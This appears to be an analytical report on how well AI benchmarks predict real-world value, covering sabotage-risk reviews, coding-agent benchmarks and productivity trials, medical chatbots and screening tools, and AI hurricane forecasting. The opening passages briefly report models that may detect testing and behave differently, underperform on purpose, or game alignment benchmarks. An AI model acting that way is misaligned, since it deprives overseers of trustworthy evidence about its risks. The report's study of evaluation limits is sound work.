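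Unlike a laboratory rat, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or perform below its real ability. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such awareness might have weakened the results, and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence resembles what doctors collect after a drug is approved, and it can likewise miss rare harms, because a few weeks of ordinary use may never include the situation in which a model would do serious harm.

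Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks only because their training taught them to game the tests.

A model can also cross an early-warning threshold before the danger is high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. An early warning should work this way, because it is of little use if it comes only when the danger does.

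### The cost of false alarms

How much doubt a developer should accept depends on the costs of both kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, e the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if:

p × e × M > C

If safeguards would prevent half of a harm 100 times as large as their cost, they are worthwhile whenever the probability of that harm is above 2%. A developer may then need to act on a weak demonstration, because few tests can reduce the probability to below 2%. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar decision for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both decisions concerned biological risk.

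There are good arguments against acting so readily. Filters that block would-be attackers also block some biologists and security researchers, and a delayed release withholds a model's benefits from everyone. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the decisions that were very costly to Anthropic commercially. He thinks the safeguards were worth it because the company had seen worrying results in uplift trials and blocked possible attempts at misuse.

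The formula can also justify almost anything if someone assumes a large enough harm. If safeguards are required whenever danger cannot be ruled out, and tests can never rule it out, every new model will need them and the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. People may then start to ignore the warnings. Safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can switch to an equally capable rival model without them, so a developer acting alone should use a lower value of e.

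Suspending sales of natalizumab protected patients from the brain infection, but it also deprived people with multiple sclerosis of an effective treatment for more than a year. The drug came back because, for many of them, the benefit outweighed the risk, which regulators could by then estimate at about one in 1,000. An AI developer that adds safeguards on weak evidence could likewise relax them after longer tests, but it has to pay for those tests and finish them before the next model replaces the one it is testing.

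## Coding agents: from passing tests to finished software

Researchers have measured AI's programming ability at almost every stage from benchmark to finished product, so we can see where gains were lost. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run programs. Its users want useful software, but the early benchmarks used a surrogate endpoint, whether its code passed a set of tests.

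### SWE-bench Verified

The best known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, usually a user's report of a bug, that the project has since resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the agent fixed the issue. The second passes on the old code and checks whether the agent broke anything else. The edited code must pass every test in both sets.

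The original SWE-bench included many tasks that no agent could reasonably solve. OpenAI paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three developers per task. It removed the 68% that at least one developer considered seriously flawed, then chose 500 of the rest. Most of these were small. The developers estimated that an experienced programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

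In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores also depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools. On another subset of SWE-bench, the older GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model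 with no information beyond the task description might struggle to score much above 84%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning used memorized information about which version of the software had introduced it. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue. Flawed tests were lowering the scores while memorization was raising them, so a gain of a few points was no longer strong evidence of better programming ability.

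OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Models could still score above 70% because some broken tasks had tests that checked only part of the requested feature, which made them too easy. Human reviewers found this fault in about 9% of the benchmark.

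### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read, violate a project's conventions or break something the tests do not cover. In an open-source project, a maintainer reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written solutions to tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes. These covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

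METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, and mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34 of 100 AI-written changes, for example, the adjusted rate would be:

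34% ÷ 0.68 = 50%

After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable solution averaged 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Around half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment may be slightly generous to the AI because it accounts for maintainers rejecting good changes but not for them accepting bad ones. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. An acceptance rate of 34% would then mean that only 41% of the changes were good.

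Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code, or passed the issue's tests without properly fixing it. The mix of problems varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers rejected much of this extra code for poor quality, so the share they accepted barely rose. Judging that update by its test score would have overestimated the benefit to maintainers. Trial-level surrogacy is meant to detect this kind of failure. The next improvement, from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, was mostly in code quality.

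Each agent in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally receives comments and tries again. Better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the problems, so METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The study measures how much test scores overstate the quality of an agent's first draft, and the gap may be much smaller for a user who is willing to send the draft back.

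Unlike in ordinary review, maintainers also ignored missing tests, which helped the AI, but they lacked the automated checks they normally rely on. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so a forecaster could not safely apply the average to a new project. There was some sign that the gap was growing over time, but the trend mostly disappeared when METR considered only the best model at each date.

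### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark to measure whether code is good enough to merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers write criteria in advance, and tests, automatic checks and language models apply them, so the maintainers do not review every answer. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution receives a weighted share of the points.

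One task calls for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines in the old way. The solution failed because a later change to the function could send the first line to one place and the rest to another. Ordinary tests of the program's output would miss this fault, since users would see the same text either way. But a maintainer might just ask for a correction, so a score of zero can understate how useful the draft was.

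Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks with 43% more blockers. It also gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Every model scored lower on the stricter version, but by very different amounts.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
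|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

These models scored within about 10 points of one another on the earlier version and 28 points apart on the new one. The earlier scores alone gave little reason to expect SWE-2 to lose half its score and GPT-6 Astra only a fifth.

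By November the highest score had risen again. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The figures come from Anthropic's own comparison, which ran Fable at a higher reasoning effort than Carbon. At its maximum reasoning-effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

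A score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. Because failed solutions score zero:

score = share of solutions that pass every blocker × average score of those solutions

No solution can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of solutions must have passed. If the passing solutions averaged 80%, the pass rate would be about 61%. The pass rate is more relevant for someone who only wants to know how often the code is acceptable.

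FrontierCode is probably a better surrogate than SWE-bench Verified, because it covers many of the faults that METR's maintainers noticed. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder to memorise. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that, since version 1.1, a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online. But the criteria only predict what a maintainer would decide, and outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks to check how accurate those predictions are.

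### Whether programmers work faster

A mergeable change saves time only if getting it from an agent takes less effort than writing it. Researchers have tested whether AI saves time by randomly choosing which programmers could use it, or for which tasks.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three field experiments at companies. Among 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs, access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed changes by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 points.

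METR's 2025 trial found instead that AI slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. On tasks where they could use AI, mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, they took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. Programmers' own impressions are therefore a poor surrogate for time saved.

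METR began a larger trial later that year and reported early results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

| Trial | People and work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Freelancers, one small new program | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues, 2024 | Company developers, ordinary work | 26% more completed changes |
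| METR, 2025 | Experts, projects they knew well | 19% more time |
| METR, 2026, returning developers | Some of the same experts, newer tools | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, 2026, new recruits | Other open-source developers, newer tools | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |

The later trials differed from the first in the work, the people and the outcome, and eventually in the models too, so the first three rows can't be read simply as one large effect shrinking under better tests. The winner's curse may explain some of the decline, since the first trial was small and its estimate imprecise.

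The change in the work could account for the whole difference between the first two results. A programmer who needs 55.8% less time works 1 ÷ (1 − 0.558) = 2.26 times as fast. In an ordinary job, though, much of the time behind each change goes on meetings, planning, waiting and review. If s is the share of time spent on work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes, then:

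total output = old output ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

With k = 2.26, output rises by 26% if s is 37%. Copilot could therefore have been as helpful in the companies as in the experiment if it helped with only 37% of the work. Nobody measured this share in these trials, so the calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

The formula cannot explain why METR's developers became slower, because speeding up part of a job cannot make the whole job take longer. In that trial, AI must have added work, such as writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting bad code. These developers also had less to gain than most, since they already knew their projects well. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, which fits this explanation.

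METR's returning developers provide the closest thing to a comparison of the same people before and after AI tools improved. Their results suggest that better tools turned a slowdown into a speedup, though the evidence is weak. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the trial likely understated the benefit and decided to redesign it.

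### From more code to more releases

A programmer who works faster may not produce more finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share the company later reversed did not rise.

This is good evidence that the extra code was not obviously defective. But the developers knew their target and could have met part of it by splitting their work into smaller changes. Companies also tend to reverse a change only when it causes noticeable trouble, so the share reversed would not reflect code that is merely hard to maintain. And if the number of changes doubles while that share stays the same, staff have twice as many failures to deal with.

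Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A real gain in coding can produce a much smaller gain in finished software. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 13. AI increases the number written to 28, a rise of 180%. The reviewers can still approve only 13, so the team's output rises by 30% and the other 15 changes join a queue. A model that wrote even more changes would only lengthen the queue. To release more, the team needs more reviewers, faster review or changes that need less checking.

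The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much releases could rise if only coding got faster. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding must have taken up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56%. The true limit may be higher, because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest rise in activity, 180%, rather than a typical one. If coding only doubled in speed, it would have taken up 46% of the work, and the limit would be an 86% increase.

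The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of finished software. If teams put more improvements into each version instead of publishing versions more often, the 30% would understate the gain. The download figures are some evidence against a large hidden gain, but downloads depend on whether people want more software, which faster programming does little to change.

### What a forecaster could have predicted

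In early 2025, when METR was running its first trial, the best agents passed the tests on 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Many people took this to mean that AI would soon save programmers a large share of their time. A forecaster could have checked by asking a few maintainers how much of the passing code they would accept. If they would accept about half, as METR later found, then agents were producing mergeable code on the first attempt in about a quarter of these fairly small tasks.

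Suppose a task takes a programmer T minutes by hand, and it takes c minutes to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability q, and the programmer does the task by hand whenever it fails, then:

expected time with AI = c + (1 − q) × T

Using the agent saves time only if q is greater than c ÷ T. For a task that takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 minutes to explain and check, the agent must succeed more than a third of the time. At a 25% success rate, the programmer would need 65 minutes on average, 5 minutes more than without AI. At 50%, the average falls to 50 minutes.

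These times are invented, and real programmers can often reuse part of a failed attempt. Still, the calculation shows that a model with real ability can slow people down, and that this can reverse quickly as the model improves. A forecaster who used it in early 2025 should have expected little benefit for experts working on familiar code, and more for people with simple, self-contained, easily checked tasks. A moderate rise in the success rate would be enough to remove METR's 19% slowdown, so treating it as a lasting fact about AI would have been a mistake.

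SWE-bench scores were least informative about releases because they do not measure how long a company takes to review code, decide what to build or persuade customers to use it. A forecaster could have estimated a rough upper limit on growth in releases by asking companies how much of their time went on writing code, then assuming that AI would make that part instant. That limit holds only while people do the remaining work at the old speed. Once agents also review and test code reliably, releases could grow much faster. The best early evidence of this would come from measurements of review and testing rather than from higher coding scores.

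## Medical chatbots and diagnostic tools: from exam scores to patients

Early claims about medical AI relied largely on licensing exam scores. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that GPT-4 could answer about 90% of American licensing exam questions correctly in 2023. An exam question includes every fact needed to answer it, such as where the pain is and how long it lasts. Patients at home have to decide what to tell a chatbot, and then what to do about its reply.

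### A randomised trial with members of the public

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether chatbots help with those decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. In one, a student develops a crippling headache on a night out. The description includes an important clue (it hurts to look down) and some distractions (he drinks regularly and has just finished his exams).

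The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Given a medical scenario, participants named the conditions they suspected and chose a next step, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports the results from an early version of the paper.

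| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | No worse than people with a model |

People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. Recognising a disease is also different from judging its urgency. On its own, Llama 3 almost always named a relevant condition but recommended the right next step less than half the time.

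### Where the diagnosis was lost

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* breaks the fall from 95% to 34% into steps. It first replaces the doctors' descriptions with patients' own wording, then single messages with whole conversations, and finally the model's answers with the participants' answers. The last column below shows each figure divided by the one above it.

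| What the researchers scored | Correct condition | Share kept from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a single message in a patient's words | 83% | 87% |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 77% |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | 53% |

Participants sometimes left out information the model needed. One whose scenario described gallstones mentioned only severe stomach pains after a takeaway, without saying where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Wording also mattered. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*, one person with the symptoms of a brain bleed described the "worst headache ever" and was correctly told to go to hospital. Another with the same symptoms called the headache "terrible",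 and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room.

The largest drop in performance came after the model had answered. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but far fewer participants included one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and participants wrote down 1.33, of which only about a third were correct. To tell good suggestions from bad ones, people need some of the medical knowledge they had hoped to get from the chatbot.

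These figures suggest that a higher exam score would have helped very little. If a new model identified every condition from the full descriptions, and the proportion lost at each later step stayed the same, participants' accuracy would rise from 34% to 36%. With the old models, it would rise to 51% if participants kept 80% of the correct suggestions they received. The breakdown comes from a single trial, and the size of the first two losses depends on the order in which researchers make the changes.

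### Why simulated patients did not reveal the problem

Bean's team also had a language model play the patient. It received the same scenario, was told to use simple language and no medical knowledge, and consulted the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, close to the 64% of real conversations in which the chatbot mentioned one. The simulation therefore probably reproduced much of the drop in accuracy during the conversation but little of the drop afterwards. A language model tends to repeat a correct suggestion it reads, whereas a person may not recognise it as the important one.

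Researchers have found similar problems outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which inflated the agents' success rates. More capable models were not consistently better at imitating people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users said things like "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real users. Telling the simulators to be less polite narrowed some differences, but developers need data from real users to know which ones to correct.

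### Newer chatbots and real patients

The Oxford trial may underestimate what a good medical chatbot can do now. Its models are old, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The researchers also used them without the instructions a finished product would include. But the participants were healthy people acting out a script. Someone who is frightened or in pain might describe their symptoms less well, or take the advice more seriously.

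A chatbot could recover some of the missing information by asking for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched their final diagnoses in 66 cases. Good questions can therefore be enough for most diagnoses, at least when a doctor asks them.

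Google has tested AMIE, a chatbot trained for medical conversations, with real patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before an appointment. In more than half of cases, its suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the preset safety rules, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. The study is encouraging evidence about supervised use, but a patient using the chatbot alone at home would have no doctor to correct it.

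OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside its own benchmark, HealthBench, and launched the product for that kind of use in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* argues that such a product needs outside testing on the most urgent cases, because telling someone to wait in an emergency can be fatal, while an unnecessary appointment mostly wastes time and money.

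### The Epic sepsis alert and eye screening in Thailand

Tools that need no conversation with a patient can also lose much of their accuracy in use. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, built a sepsis alert into its software, and hundreds of the country's hospitals had access to it. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the alert. This measure is the probability that the tool scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

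*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the threshold tested, the alert flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of that 12% antibiotics in time. The alert found 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, about one for every 38 stays flagged.

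A later Michigan study suggests that the earlier figures looked better because much of the tool's apparent accuracy came from records of what doctors had already done. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the tool ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they included scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they excluded scores recorded after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. In 2022, Epic revised the tool to reduce the role of antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients.

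Google's eye-screening system had stronger early evidence. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and had matched specialists on large collections of photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Nurses often took photographs quickly, in rooms they could not darken. Patients whose images were rejected could have to travel to a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

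The system remained accurate on usable photographs. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics and found that the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In 2024 Google said the system had supported 600,000 screenings worldwide and announced plans for six million more over ten years, mainly in India and Thailand. Unlike the sepsis alert, the system could already do its task, and clinics could fix many of its problems with better lighting, connections and procedures.

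### Support for doctors and other clinicians

People with medical training may get more from a chatbot than the public does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed prepared cases. Those using a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which details to enter and could judge the reply better than Bean's participants could. However, because the cases were prepared, the students didn't have to get the facts from a patient.

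The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an audit of 100 cases, reviewers rated 85 of the first version's replies good or outstanding and none harmful. But clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically and interrupts only for serious problems.

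Korom's team, which included staff from Penda and OpenAI, then compared 39,849 visits with and without the new version. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When language models graded the visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%, so a developer who relied on automatic grading would have overestimated the benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

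In a later randomised trial at the same chain, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

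Errors in a clinician's notes are a surrogate endpoint, and this trial could not establish that reducing them makes patients healthier, nor could it rule out a modest benefit. About 2% of patients had a bad outcome without AI, so a tool that prevented a quarter of those outcomes would help only five patients in every 1,000.

Some of the tool's good advice also had no effect because clinicians did not follow it. Experts judged 92% of a sample of red alerts to be safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed only 20% fully and another 57% in part. Persuading clinicians to follow every alert would be risky. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), which evaluated a similar tool in African primary care, found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended in the final notes. That tool's advice fully removed a risk from the clinician's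 original notes in 118 visits.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared health workers' decisions in Nigeria with laboratory tests and the judgement of doctors who saw the same patients. Reviewers preferred the notes that workers had revised with AI, but the workers became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. Favourable reviews of the notes were therefore a poor guide to whether AI had improved an important decision, which patients to test.

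Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a randomised trial in which symptoms improved more among users of a therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it receive neither treatment nor attention. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes another trial that found no benefit for women during pregnancy or after birth. The first result supports that chatbot for those users but is not good evidence for therapy chatbots in general.

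### A successful trial in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial provides stronger evidence of benefit. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those the AI scored as highest risk. Radiologists in this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings (Hernström et al., 2025).

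Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did so with far less work for radiologists. It has not yet shown an effect on deaths.

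Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) had earlier compared the tool with 101 radiologists on 2,652 real examinations, and found an area under the curve of 0.84 for the AI and 0.81 for the radiologists. This advantage was much smaller than one might expect from an exam score of 95%, but the study used the same kind of image that the tool would later receive and checked its answers against patients' actual diagnoses.

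### What a medical benchmark can justify

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, argue that developers should use benchmarks only to choose promising candidates and justify deployment with studies that follow a tool in practice. They note that many systems with high accuracy on past data have failed, while others with modest scores have helped patients. The sepsis alert and the mammography tool fit this description.

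Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that researchers can check a benchmark against hospital records. They would match each exam question to real patients with the same condition, then test whether a model's accuracy on the questions predicts its accuracy on the patients. Their first experiments found substantial gaps in popular benchmarks. Among the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% of evaluations used exam-based benchmarks and 40% used hospital data.

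Patient records would make benchmarks more realistic, but they also have limits. The sepsis alert was built from records, and its score still partly reflected doctors' suspicions. A record also contains what a clinician chose to write down, so it cannot show what a patient would have typed into a chatbot or whether the patient would have followed the reply. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* proposes that benchmark designers state who writes the questions, whether the model can ask for more information and who makes the final decision, so that users can test these assumptions in their own setting. By its estimate, better benchmarks could have revealed about half the gap in the Oxford trial, and only a study of people's decisions could have revealed the rest.

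Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about deployment for any tool whose benefit depends on what people do with its answers. But the case for better benchmarks is strong for tools that do a narrow job with standard inputs. The demonstrations that held up best, in mammography and later in eye screening, tested tools on images like those they would receive in use, where trained staff already had a procedure for acting on the results. The tools' ability to detect disease held up, but any gain in survival or sight has yet to be measured. A comparable demonstration of a chatbot for home use would need to have ordinary people describe their own symptoms, and would score what they decided to do.

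## Hurricane forecasts and driverless cars

A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, whereas patients can leave out facts or ignore advice. AI hurricane models went from tests on past storms to beating many official American forecasts within about three years. Driverless cars took far longer. They handled traffic on a closed course in 2007, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

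### Tests on past storms

Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how air moves, while an AI model learns from decades of weather records. It takes in the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours ahead, and then uses that prediction to make the next one. To test it, researchers train it on earlier years, give it the weather at the start of a later storm, and measure how far the predicted path is from the actual one.

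*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) cites an early test of Google DeepMind's GraphCast on storms from 2018 to 2021. GraphCast's typical track error five days ahead was about 10% smaller than that of the main physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But research teams located storms in different ways, and one included only strong storms that hit China. DeMaria's team therefore applied the US National Hurricane Center's scoring rules to four AI models, using every northern-hemisphere storm from May to November 2023.

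The AI models predicted tracks about as well as the best conventional models. Adding them to an average of the Center's usual models cut track errors by up to 11%, the equivalent of more than five years of ordinary progress. The AI models were much worse at predicting a storm's maximum wind speed. A simple statistical forecast, based on the storm's current state and the behaviour of past storms, did better. Three of the 1,200 or so forecasts contained winds above 500 knots. The researchers removed these because any forecaster would have spotted the fault.

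The strength forecasts were poor partly because the models divide the atmosphere into squares about 28 km wide, which blur the narrow ring of strongest winds. Google DeepMind's next hurricane model was also trained on records of nearly 5,000 storms, and predicts maximum wind directly. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, found that direct prediction clearly improved the strength forecasts, but that the extra training made little difference if they still estimated a storm's strength from the model's weather maps.

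Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reported tests of an AI model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's five-day forecasts placed storms an average of 140 km closer to their true positions than the European Centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. It also predicted storm strength more accurately than a leading high-resolution model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) put the gain at about one day, meaning that three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

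### Two live seasons

Google DeepMind began publishing live forecasts in June 2025, which the Center's forecasters could use. The Center issues an official forecast for each storm every six hours and scores them all after the season. The table gives average errors for 2025 from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), with distances converted to kilometres.

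| Ocean and days ahead | Track: official | Track: DeepMind | Track: European physics-based model | Wind: official | Wind: DeepMind |
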